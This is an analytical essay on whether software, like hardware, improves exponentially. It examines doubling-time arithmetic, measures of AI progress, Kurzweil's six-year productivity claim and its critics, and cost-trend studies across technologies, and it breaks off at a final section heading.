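# Does software improve exponentially, as hardware has? The argument for sudden AI advances and its assumptions

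## The argument and what it assumes

Computer hardware has improved exponentially for most of its history. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the period to two years, and engineers came to call this Moore's law. People also use the name loosely for growth in computing power per dollar. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a critique of forecasts of runaway machine intelligence, the philosopher Thorstad counts 3,500 transistors on the best chips of 1972 and 114 billion on those of 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, or almost exactly 25 doublings in 50 years.

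Software is the programs and methods that run on the chips. One argument for expecting sudden advances in artificial intelligence holds that software obeys, or soon will obey, a law of the same kind. Its best-known proponent is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose "law of accelerating returns", as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts, treats exponential progress in technology as proof that machines will far outstrip present human intelligence. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

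1. The quality of software grows exponentially.
2. The capability in question, for instance doing any mental work that a person can do, lies a finite distance further up the same curve.
3. Therefore software will soon have that capability.

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg and Shulman (2010) set out what they call the hardware argument: Moore's law will make processors with the power of a human brain cheap by, say, 2040; these processors will lead to human-level AI within 30 years; and human-level AI will set off an intelligence explosion. Critics usually attack the middle step, because having a fast machine doesn't mean knowing what program to run on it. Proponents of the argument would want a law of software growth because it would fill this gap.

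As stated, the argument does not support its conclusion. The two premises show at most that software will have the capability at some date if the growth lasts, and showing that it will have it soon requires numbers.

### How long an exponential takes

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. The time it takes to double, called the doubling time, is then constant. Exponential growth can be slow. In a series of posts for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, the computer scientist Ed Felten gave the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

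The waiting time follows directly from the definition:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target level ÷ present level)

The number of doublings that remain is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the present level. A target a thousand times the present level is about ten doublings away, since ten doublings multiply the level by 1,024.

| Doubling time | Target 10 times the present level | Target 1,000 times | Target 1,000,000 times |
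|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 3 years | about 10 years | about 20 years |
| 6 years | about 20 years | about 60 years | about 120 years |
| 18 years | about 60 years | about 180 years | about 360 years |

All nine entries describe exponential growth, but some fall within a few years and others beyond the lifetime of anyone now alive. Thorstad makes the same point with growth of 2 per cent a year, which takes almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold gain.

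The wait is proportional to the doubling time but rises only with the logarithm of the distance to the target. If a forecaster puts the target at a thousand times the present level and it is really a million times, the true wait is only twice the forecast. If the forecaster assumes a doubling time of one year and it is really six, the true wait is six times the forecast. This is a strength of the argument, which can hold even when the distance to the target is very poorly known, provided the growth continues and the doubling time is short.

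### What doubles when software improves

The formula takes a ratio as its input. For chips, this ratio is easy to calculate because anyone can count components, and a count of zero means there are none. Researchers can't count software quality that way, so they use stand-ins such as error rates, test scores and running times. The choice of stand-in can determine whether the trend is exponential.

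Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a later post in Felten's series, makes the general point that the same progress can be linear on one measure and exponential on another. If a measure rises by one each year (10, 11, 12, 13), then 2 raised to the power of that measure doubles every year (1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192). Taking logarithms of the second measure gives a straight line again. Both measures rank the same programs in the same order. Chess ratings are the standard example. The claim that "software improves exponentially" is therefore incomplete without a named measure. For Felten, the question to settle is which measure is the natural one for the task.

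On many popular measures of AI progress, equal gains in score may not reflect equal progress. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, notes that scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers test AI systems, are typically the fraction of tasks solved. They therefore depend on which tasks the designers included, and a gain of ten points in one part of the scale may reflect far more progress than ten points in another. Lizka is less concerned about measures that estimate a real-world quantity, such as time or profit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further, denying that any current measure of AI capability has even intervals, as the Celsius scale does, where one degree is always the same amount of warming. Claims about doubling also require a true zero. Celsius lacks one, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

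Compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a computation uses, provides a sounder measure. Training compute is the part that developers use to build a model. Software progress can be measured by how much compute a program or training method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The less it needs, the higher its software efficiency. A new method's efficiency gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed. Because the number of operations has a true zero, "half as many" has a clear meaning. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) applied this approach to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute, equivalent to efficiency doubling about every 16 months.

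The other way is to hold the resource fixed and measure how much the results improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this rise in performance for a given amount of spending the "performance effect". It calls the falling cost of a given performance the "access effect", because it lets more developers reach that level. A single improvement in method produces both, but only the access effect is measured in units that can safely be compared as ratios.

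Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured the same progress both ways. They took the results of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a single capability score to each model. They then related the score to training compute:

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the score a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and k was 0.168. At fixed compute, better methods therefore added about 0.3 points a year, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and its successor GPT-5 scores 2.65. At a fixed score, the compute requirement fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. These are the same finding, although the score rises in a straight line and the compute requirement falls exponentially, halving in under five months. The score also tracks the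 logarithm of the length of task a model can complete, and on the mapping that Ho and colleagues fitted, a gain of 0.3 points multiplies that length by about three. So a year of better methods can be described as a gain of 0.3 points, a threefold increase in task length or a sixfold cut in compute. The score's zero and unit are arbitrary, so GPT-5 cannot sensibly be called 1.7 times as capable as GPT-4. The estimates are also uncertain, and depending on which family of models is used to estimate k, the yearly cut in compute could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold.

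Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, which gives the amount of compute the old methods would have needed for the same performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that this measure is relative, since it depends on the performance level chosen for the comparison. It is also still a measure of the compute required. If one model matches another with a tenth of the compute, its methods are ten times as efficient, but Lewis observes that it would not necessarily be ten times as capable with the same compute.

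### Six assumptions

For the argument to deliver a date, six things have to hold.

1. There is a scale for software progress on which a doubling has a meaning. Two measures of the same programs, one exponential and one straight, with no reason to prefer either, would refute this. Measures of compute meet the requirement most easily, though they track what a result costs and leave open what it is worth.

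2. Software has in fact grown exponentially on that scale. Any two points fit an exponential, so "a thousandfold in 20 years" proves nothing by itself. The evidence has to be a series that grows by roughly the same factor in equal periods. A doubling time that lengthens would count against the assumption, and so would long flat stretches broken by a few leaps. Sandberg and Shulman thought the second pattern likely if AI depends on rare insights that extra researchers cannot hurry. In that case, they wrote, progress should be "slow, intermittent and possibly unpredictable".

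3. The growth will last. It need not last for ever, only for the doublings that remain, which for a thousandfold gap means ten. A ceiling below the target would refute the assumption, for example a mathematical proof that no program can do the task in fewer steps. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues from sorting algorithms, where the largest gains came early, between BubbleSort in 1956 and QuickSort in 1959, and later ones were slight. A commenter answered that the curve for AI may well flatten, but far above human level. Both sides thus accept that growth levels off, and the dispute is over where. There is also the matter of effort. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 while research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, Thorstad notes, because the industry kept pouring in more labour and capital. A steady curve in the past may have rested on a rising budget.

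4. The needed capability sits at a known level on the same scale. Two systems with the same measured level, only one of which has the capability, would refute this. The logarithm forgives a wrong distance, but it cannot help with a capability that is not on the curve at all. John Q (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a response to Kurzweil, allowed that computers would improve a thousandfold in 20 years and pointed out that they might then do much the same things as before, only faster and at almost no cost. Some forecasts deal with the problem by naming a threshold, such as a quantity of effective compute, and extending the trend until it crosses. The extension may be sound, but in Lewis's view the threshold carries the weight, because it is the only link between the measure and anything people care about.

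5. The doubling time is short for the distance left. Here the test is arithmetic. To cover a thousandfold gap within 20 years, software has to double every two years or faster, and a measured doubling time of six years would rule that date out, however regular the growth.

6. Someone has separated out hardware's contribution. Programs also do more each year because they run on better machines, and an argument about software cannot claim that part of the gain. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to a set accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 200-fold. By the rates they cite, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, which gives a factor of 4 over the period. The compute needed halved every nine months, which gives about 40. Together these make 160, so most of this fall was software's doing. If the gain disappears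 when old and new programs run with equal compute on the same machine, the assumption is false.

The separation in the sixth assumption can also fail, less obviously, when efficiency gains are scale-dependent, meaning that a method saves little on small computations and a great deal on large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the gains in training language models are of this kind. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so a few scale-dependent methods would look like a steady flow of new ideas on a graph of efficiency against time. Efficiency would then stop rising at the old rate once compute stopped growing. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that, among the best-performing models, the share of performance explained by the scale of training compute rose over time from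 77 to 88 per cent.

### Why fast growth is not yet a sudden advance

If all six assumptions hold and the doubling time is one year, software reaches a quarter of the target level two years before the target date and half of it one year before, so anyone who follows the measure can see the target coming. The point at which an exponential curve seems to take off depends on the scale of the graph's vertical axis, and extending the scale upward moves that point to a later date. Computing power is the best precedent. By Felten's figures, it grew at 60 per cent a year over several decades, roughly ten-billion-fold in all, and its effects on society and the economy came gradually.

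Smooth progress can still produce a sudden result if progress below some threshold is of little use. A translation program that garbles one sentence in three may save a translator no time, because every sentence needs checking, but the same program with one error in a thousand sentences may replace most of the work. Pilz and colleagues similarly distinguish performance, meaning a hard metric such as the error rate in predicting the next word, from capabilities, meaning the problems that a system can solve in the world. They write that performance rises continuously, while capabilities may appear abruptly. How quickly a capability appears depends on the doubling time. If a program is useless at half the target level and fully useful at the target, the change takes one doubling, which could be one year or eighteen years.

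Sandberg and Shulman describe a threshold at which AI could advance suddenly even if software does not improve exponentially. If software is the hard part and human-level AI arrives late, hardware will have kept improving in the meantime, and there will be enough machines to run a great many copies of the program, or much faster ones, as soon as it works. If the program worked early, hardware would be scarce and the rise would be gentler. On this account, rapid software progress makes the advance less sudden.

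The other way for progress to be sudden is for the doubling time to shrink. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten or more doublings take just under two years. Mathematicians call growth hyperbolic when it approaches infinity at a finite date. Thorstad works through a model of this type by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. If the doubling time stayed at 7.5 months, the same thousandfold gain would take more than six years.

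The argument needs the doubling time to shrink, and the usual proposed cause is feedback, in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that dangerous capabilities "may emerge very suddenly" through such a loop, even with no new hardware. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten doubted that the process could reach a literal singularity, which would require the doubling time to fall to zero, because he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting that. Accelerating trends have misled forecasters before. A well-known 1960 model fitted hyperbolic growth to world population, which implied an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the population is now projected to level off at around 11 billion.

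Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so the first premise of the argument does not support the claim that the doubling time will shrink. Decades of steady doubling would show that feedback had not yet shortened the doubling time, and the case for a later change would need other evidence.

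## Kurzweil's claim that software productivity doubles every six years

In 2001, Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every year. He was answering critics who doubted that software was improving much at all, a doubt programmers had voiced since the 1980s.

### Brooks on essential and accidental complexity

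The best-known statement of this doubt is the computer scientist Fred Brooks's 1986 paper "No Silver Bullet". He argued that no single advance in technology or management would bring a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He also denied that software would ever see twofold gains every two years, as hardware did.

Brooks divided the difficulty of programming into accidental and essential complexity. Accidental complexity comes from the tools ("accidental" in Aristotle's sense of not being part of a thing's nature). Early programmers wrote in assembly language, which spells out the chip's instructions one by one, and waited for the machine to run their work in a batch with other people's. High-level languages and interactive computers removed most of this complexity. Essential complexity comes from the problem itself. If users want a program to do 30 different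 things, somebody has to work out all 30, whatever the language.

Brooks thought that by 1986 programmers were spending most of their time on the essential part. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of a programmer's time, tools that eliminated it would multiply productivity by 1 ÷ (1 − *a*). With a share of one half, productivity could at most double, and a tenfold gain would need a share of 90 per cent. Better tools alone therefore can't keep productivity growing exponentially, because each improvement leaves less accidental work for the next to remove. Brooks thought a series of innovations aimed at the essential part could still bring large gains. He recommended growing a program in small steps that each leave it working, and paying great designers as well as great managers, since the best designers might be ten times as good as ordinary ones.

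Brooks's figures allow for faster growth than his title suggests. He ruled out a tenfold gain in a decade, or doubling every three years, only for a single invention. For all advances combined, he ruled out doubling every two years, which is a 32-fold gain in a decade. Kurzweil's six-year doubling is a little over threefold in a decade, so one could accept both men's figures. They would then disagree only about how long the growth can last.

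### Lanier's brittle software

The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier made a harsher case in *One Half a Manifesto*, a 2000 essay on the website Edge. He was criticizing people who expected Moore's law to produce superhuman machines within a few decades. He wrote that software's core techniques had not kept up with hardware and proposed, partly as a joke, a "reverse Moore's Law" in which programs get slower and more bloated as chips get faster, until they have used up the gain. He admitted that this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved.

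Lanier thought the main problem was what he called brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", so a small error can stop a whole program. New programs also have to fit exactly with old ones, which nobody dares to replace. As a system grows, its programmers spend a larger share of their time reconciling pieces that different people wrote for different purposes.

His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. Around 1990 it took about an hour. Ten years later, on a far faster laptop, it had to run overnight. One reason he gave is that the work often grows faster than the data. If the number of operations rises with the square of the amount of data, a hundred times as much data needs 10,000 times as many operations, and a chip that is 100 times faster will take 100 times as long. Another is that the parts of a computer improve at different rates. On his laptop,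 the disk's capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connection to it, and a faster chip doesn't speed up that connection.

Lanier's laptop example is weak evidence that software had got worse. He measured the wait, which had grown. But if the new disk held 100 times as many files and the program took eight hours to index them instead of one, it was indexing about 12 times as many files an hour. Neither measure separates the program's performance from the disk's.

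Lanier also asked, more generally, whether software is unwieldy only because people write it badly or because of something in its nature. If people are at fault, better programmers, perhaps machines, could fix it. He suspected that some of the difficulty might be intrinsic, because in the systems we know, the parts that change quickly can't change very much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug, but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome such problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", a view close to Sandberg and Shulman's worry about rare insights. In a follow-up, *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), he added that bigger and faster computers do not imply an exponentially improving computer science, and asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted.

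### Kurzweil's evidence

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that plenty of complex software hardly ever fails, such as the programs that land aircraft or monitor patients in intensive care. He said anyone who thought old software was better should try working on a 15-year-old computer. He argued that programs were slow because users kept asking for more features, and that if they stopped, faster machines would soon remove the delays.

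That last answer is about hardware, and so is his answer about choosing points. He wrote that the trends became clearer as he added more devices to his graphs, and that no calculating device of 1901 could match the price-performance of one from 2001. The essay has no such graphs for software. He offered two comparisons, each with only a start and an end point.

The first was speech recognition. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that knew 1,000 words and needed three hours of training, meaning that the user had to read aloud while the program adapted to the voice. By 2001, $50 bought one that knew 100,000 words and needed five minutes. It could also follow continuous speech, and it was much more accurate. The doubling time over those 16 years depends on what one counts:

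| Measure | 1985 | 2001 | Improvement | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $50 | 100-fold | 2.4 years |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 100,000 words | 100-fold | 2.4 years |
| Words per dollar | 0.2 | 2,000 | 10,000-fold | 1.2 years |
| Training by the user | 3 hours | 5 minutes | 36-fold | 3.1 years |

None of these figures is six years, and none measures software alone. Price depends heavily on the size of the market, because a program costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy. A developer who needs to earn $5 million can sell 1,000 copies at $5,000 or 100,000 copies at $50. The whole fall in price could have come from a hundredfold increase in buyers, with no technical progress. The thousand most common words make up most of what people say, so a program that recognizes 100,000 words is more useful than one that recognizes 1,000, but not 100 times as useful. Accuracy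 probably mattered most to users, but Kurzweil gave no figure for it.

The 2001 customer also ran the program on a much faster computer, which could search a larger vocabulary in the time it takes to speak a word. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year, computing power per dollar would have grown about 65,000-fold in 16 years, more than the gain in words per dollar. At one doubling every two years, it would have grown 256-fold, equal to eight of the roughly 13 doublings in words per dollar. The example is therefore consistent with either large or very small improvements in speech software. Running the 1985 program on a 2001 computer would have helped show which occurred.

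Kurzweil's second comparison came from his own companies. He wrote that teams of three or four people now did in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. A dozen people working for a year put in 144 person-months. If "a few months" means three, the new teams put in between nine and 12. That is a 12- to 16-fold gain, or a doubling every six to seven years, which is close to his estimate. But his wording allows other readings. If the new team had four people working for six months, the doubling time becomes almost ten years. If the old team had 15 people working for 18 months and the new one had three working for three months, it falls to about five years.

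The anecdote is at least about making software, but it has gaps. Kurzweil was the only judge of whether the old and new projects were comparable. He also had 25 more years of experience by the end, and presumably knew better what to build. Some of the gain may have come from using fewer people, because small teams waste less effort on coordination (12 people form 66 pairs who may have to consult each other, and four people form six). Hardware also played a part. Kurzweil credited better development tools and class libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, but these make heavy demands on a computer. Programmers in 1976 could not have used so much machine time to save their own. The libraries do count against a strict reading of Brooks, because a programmer who uses one skips essential work that somebody else has already done.

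Even if the six-year figure is right, it describes growth in programmers' output, which doesn't mean that their programs get better at the same rate. Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy enough computing power to emulate the human brain by 2020, and the software to follow around 2030. Doubling every six years multiplies productivity by about 28 between 2001 and 2030. That would be enough only if human-level AI was a job about 28 times too big for the programmers available in 2001. Nobody could have known the size of the job without knowing what program to write. The argument's fourth assumption is that the target sits at a known level on the scale, but no known level of programmer productivity corresponds to human intelligence.

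The six-year figure is also hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's wider theory. His law of accelerating returns holds that an evolutionary process speeds up because each stage provides better methods for creating the next. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique, traces the law to his use of Moore's law as a template for technology in general. Software should be a good case for the law, since programmers' tools are themselves software. If the law holds for software, the doubling time should be getting shorter. Kurzweil's anecdote covers only two dates, so it can't show whether the pace changed, and in 2005 he repeated the six-year estimate.

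Kurzweil offered better evidence in 2005. He reported that between 1945 and 1985, the number of operations needed to solve a standard problem in partial differential equations, the kind that describe heat and fluid flow, fell by a factor of 300,000. That means efficiency doubled every 2.2 years, not counting any gains from faster chips. But he warned that such gains were much less predictable than those in hardware, because one new algorithm could increase speed as much as years of chip improvements. He also admitted that he lacked the data to calculate a doubling time for software complexity.

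### The brain as a source of methods

Kurzweil did not base his forecast of human-level AI on any of these trends. In 2005 he wrote that it did not rely on further gains in software efficiency, because hardware would keep accelerating. He expected the methods of intelligence to come from reverse engineering the brain. Researchers would scan it region by region, build mathematical models of what each region does, and run the same methods on computers. In 2001 he expected detailed models of several hundred brain regions within 30 years. By 2005 he expected them within 20 years, which moved the date from 2031 to 2025.

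Kurzweil could point to the work of the researcher Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. A speech recogniser that used these models could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple, since the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. But the length of a design is a poor guide to how hard it is to find, just as a safe's combination is hard to guess even though it is only a few digits long.

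To estimate when this plan would succeed, Kurzweil needed a rate of progress for brain research, and he again argued that it was exponential. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he reasoned in his 2005 book that understanding of the brain must be growing exponentially, because the resolution of brain scanners and the size of the databases of scans and models were both doubling every year, and modelling followed close behind the data. AI Impacts objects that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with the progress of hardware, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

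Understanding may also grow more slowly than data. Suppose each new insight into the brain takes ten times as much data as the one before. While the data double every year, an insight would come about every 3.3 years, so understanding would grow linearly even though the databases grew exponentially. If each insight took only a fixed amount of new data, insights would also grow exponentially. We can't tell from the growth of the databases which of these is true.

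The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized the plan in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. According to Proulx's (2007) summary, McDermott argued that Kurzweil had not proved that an AI singularity was near, that scanning a brain into a computer would still leave us without an understanding of human intelligence, and that it was unrealistic to suppose that machines would go on increasing their abilities without limit.

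The second criticism weakens Kurzweil's schedule the most. A perfect copy of a brain might think as well as the original without anyone knowing why, so he could reach human-level AI by copying alone. But he also promised to extract the brain's methods, combine them with the speed and memory of machines, and improve on the result. That requires an explanation of how the brain works, and he needs some reason to think that getting from a working copy to an explanation would take years rather than centuries.

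The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in the same journal with *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). According to Proulx, Goertzel took Kurzweil's route to have four stages: scan brains, build emulations, study the emulations, and then create AI systems that can improve themselves. On this reading, researchers emulate the brain before they understand it. This is a reasonable answer to McDermott, since an experimenter can stop, alter and rerun an emulation in ways that no living brain allows, but it leaves open how long studying the emulations would take.

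Goertzel thought Kurzweil too sure of his dates and wanted confidence intervals on them. Because the question was so uncertain, he preferred to lay out scenarios, from steady progress through dead ends to several kinds of singularity. He also proposed an alternative to emulating the brain, in which learning programs could control characters in online virtual worlds such as Second Life, perhaps beginning with talking parrots, and learn language from thousands of human players. He thought this might succeed before anyone could emulate a whole brain. He considered human-level AI achievable within the lifetimes of people then living, but he based his case on a research programme and not on the doubling time of software productivity.

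### The claims in 2026

Kurzweil's predicted dates have held up better than his account of how AI would get there. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by 2029, and expected the software of human intelligence by about 2030. In 2007 many AI researchers worked on narrow problems, and such goals were marginal in the field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats as a real possibility that AI systems "could rapidly eclipse human experts across most domains". Kurzweil has also kept to his later date for the singularity, his term for the merger of human and artificial intelligence. A review of his latest book for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, gives that date as about 2045.

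However, the progress came from sources other than reverse engineering the brain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists the software advances that now matter as more efficient training, better synthetic data and training environments, better management of research, and new paradigms in AI. Modellers also did not produce detailed models of all the brain's regions by 2025. Kurzweil can still claim some credit, because he never called the brain the only route, and he favoured neural networks and other self-organising methods, whose behaviour their designers often can't predict. Notes on a talk he gave to AI researchers, by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, include the remark that AI had not yet got much information from brain science. Today's large neural networks also weaken McDermott's second criticism, because their developers built very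 capable systems without first understanding intelligence, either in brains or in the networks.

The six-year doubling is harder to judge. It implies another 18-fold gain between 2001 and 2026, so a project that took three or four people three months in 2001 should now take one person two or three weeks. That sounds right, or even too slow, for some projects, but Kurzweil never specified which projects count. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argues that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they are close to unfalsifiable, and this estimate fits that description. AI that writes code makes the estimate even harder to test. Productivity here means output per person-month, so as machines take over the programming, person-months shrink towards zero and the ratio grows without limit, however good or bad the software is.

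AI methods have probably improved much faster than Kurzweil's figure, when measured by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Ho and colleagues' central estimate, which is very uncertain, is that the efficiency of these methods doubles about 15 times as fast. This does not confirm or refute Kurzweil's 2001 claim, which was about programmers' labour.

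## How general exponential trends are across technologies

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns covers technology in general, so for him the history of chips is also evidence about software. The strength of that evidence depends on how common exponential improvement is and how much its rate varies between technologies.

### Cost records for 66 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs for 62 technologies over periods of 10 to 39 years. The costs of brewing beer and laying gas pipelines fell roughly exponentially, as the cost of computing did, but more slowly. This is evidence against the view of Bill Gates, whom they quote, that exponential improvement is rare and that the computer industry had left people "spoiled and deeply confused".

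*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used an overlapping set of 66 technologies, 53 of which had become cheaper by a statistically significant amount. The table converts some of their average rates into yearly percentages.

| Technology | Yearly change in cost | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | −44% | 14 months |
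| Transistors | −39% | 17 months |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | −36% | 18 months |
| Solar modules | −10% | 7 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | −4% | 17 years |
| Beer (Japan) | −3% | 23 years |
| Milk (US) | −2% | 35 years |
| Crude oil | no clear trend | none |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | none (doubles in 5 years) |

At these rates a thousandfold fall in cost takes about eight years for DNA sequencing and centuries for milk.

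The evidence for the exponential shape is weaker than the number of technologies suggests. Japanese beer became about 40 per cent cheaper over 17 years. An exponential curve and a straight line with those endpoints never differ by more than about 3 per cent, while a typical random change in the cost of beer was 5 per cent in a single year, so nobody could tell the two shapes apart. Memory chips became roughly ten million times cheaper in 36 years, which no straight line can match. The firm evidence for exponentials therefore comes from technologies that improved quickly, most of which are computer hardware.

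The technologies are also not a random sample. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find on products whose function had stayed the same. Aluminium easily meets that condition, but a word processor from 2013 does much more than one from 1983. Neither collection includes any software.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) uses patents to estimate improvement rates even for technologies whose performance has not been measured. It sorts all US patents into 1,757 technologies and infers a yearly rate for each, from 1.9 to 228.8 per cent, with software among the fastest. It bases the link between patents and progress on about 30 technologies whose performance researchers had measured. Researchers had rarely if ever measured software's performance, so the high rates for software are predictions from other technologies.

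Records of extreme performance look less regular than records of cost. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers eleven series, including land speed, bridge spans and the fuel efficiency of tractors. The series contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average. For example, lasers made the brightest artificial light ten billion times brighter in 16 years, but the record then did not improve for 19 years. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, and some may only reflect a lack of demand, such as for longer bridges. Still, long plateaus after long periods of progress are evidently common.

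### Forecasting with a random walk

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how far a forecaster could have relied on past trends in cost. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost drifts at a constant average rate and also takes a random step each year:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and K is the typical size of a shock. A forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes to estimate μ, then extends that rate for τ years. The forecast can go wrong because new shocks pile up, which adds K² to the variance of the error every year. It can also go wrong because past shocks have distorted the estimate of μ. That mistake repeats every year, so its share of the variance grows with the square of the horizon. Together:

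variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated the average yearly change in the logarithm of the price (μ) at −0.10 and the standard deviation of those changes (K) at 0.15. Over ten years, the logarithm is expected to fall by 1, which means a price of $0.30. The variance of the forecast is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33), or 0.29, so the standard deviation is 0.54. Two standard deviations each way give a 95 per cent range of $0.10 to $0.89. With the same μ and K but only five yearly changes, the range would widen to between $0.06 and $1.56.

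Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making about 6,400 forecasts from past dates, each using only the previous six years of costs and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because shocks tend to persist from one year to the next. Allowing for this widens the solar range based on the 33-year record to between $0.07 and $1.29. At the longest horizons, where there was less data, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

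The formula implies that long forecasts based on a short record of software progress are very uncertain. Once the horizon is longer than the record, the main source of error is the estimated rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. Suppose a type of software has doubled in efficiency every year for five years, with shocks of the usual size for that pace. The forecast for the next ten years is ten doublings, but the lower end of the 95 per cent range is between one and two doublings and the upper end is almost nineteen. Persistent shocks would widen this range further. Shorter forecasts are much safer. Ho and colleagues extended their AI capability score only three years, to about 4.4 in October 2028, and still warned that the trend might already have changed.

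### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of making aeroplanes, proposed a law that does not mention time. Each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, cuts the cost of a unit by the same fraction:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^ω

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate that the cost of solar modules falls by 23 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production (an experience exponent, ω, of −0.38), however long the doubling takes. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

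Wright's law is usually hard to distinguish from a law in which costs fall with the calendar. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by a constant *r* each year, Wright's law makes the logarithm of cost change by ω × *r* each year, so cost falls exponentially. For solar modules, ω was −0.38 and *r* was 0.318, which gives −0.121, the same drift that Lafond and colleagues measured from costs alone. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost all of their 62 technologies. In tests on past data, forecasts based on Wright's law were only slightly better than those based on the calendar. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

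The two laws give different predictions when the pace of production changes. The costs of transistors and of phenol, a chemical used to make plastics, both fell by about 45 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production. But cumulative production of transistors doubled every 14 months and that of phenol every eight years, so transistors became cheaper by 39 per cent a year and phenol by 7.5 per cent. If Wright's law is right, transistors improved so quickly because people kept buying so many more of them, and they would have improved more slowly if the market had stagnated.

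The causation in Wright's law may run the other way, from lower costs to higher production, because cheaper products sell better. Lafond and colleagues mention research on technologies that improved a lot before anyone had produced much. Wright's law is also hard to apply to software because it is unclear what to count as production. Making more copies of a program teaches programmers nothing about programming. Research effort or the number of programs written would be a better measure, but then the past rate of progress would last only as long as the effort kept growing.

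A forecaster also has to decide what counts as one technology. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, studied electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. There are two main types, which need different materials and factories, and Chinese and Western firms make both. If all electrolysers share one learning curve, building only one type also makes the other cheaper. If each type has its own curve in each region, there are four curves. The two assumptions give very different cost forecasts. "Software" is a much broader category than electrolysers, and advances in chess programs may not improve payroll systems.

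### Do exponentials need identical parts?

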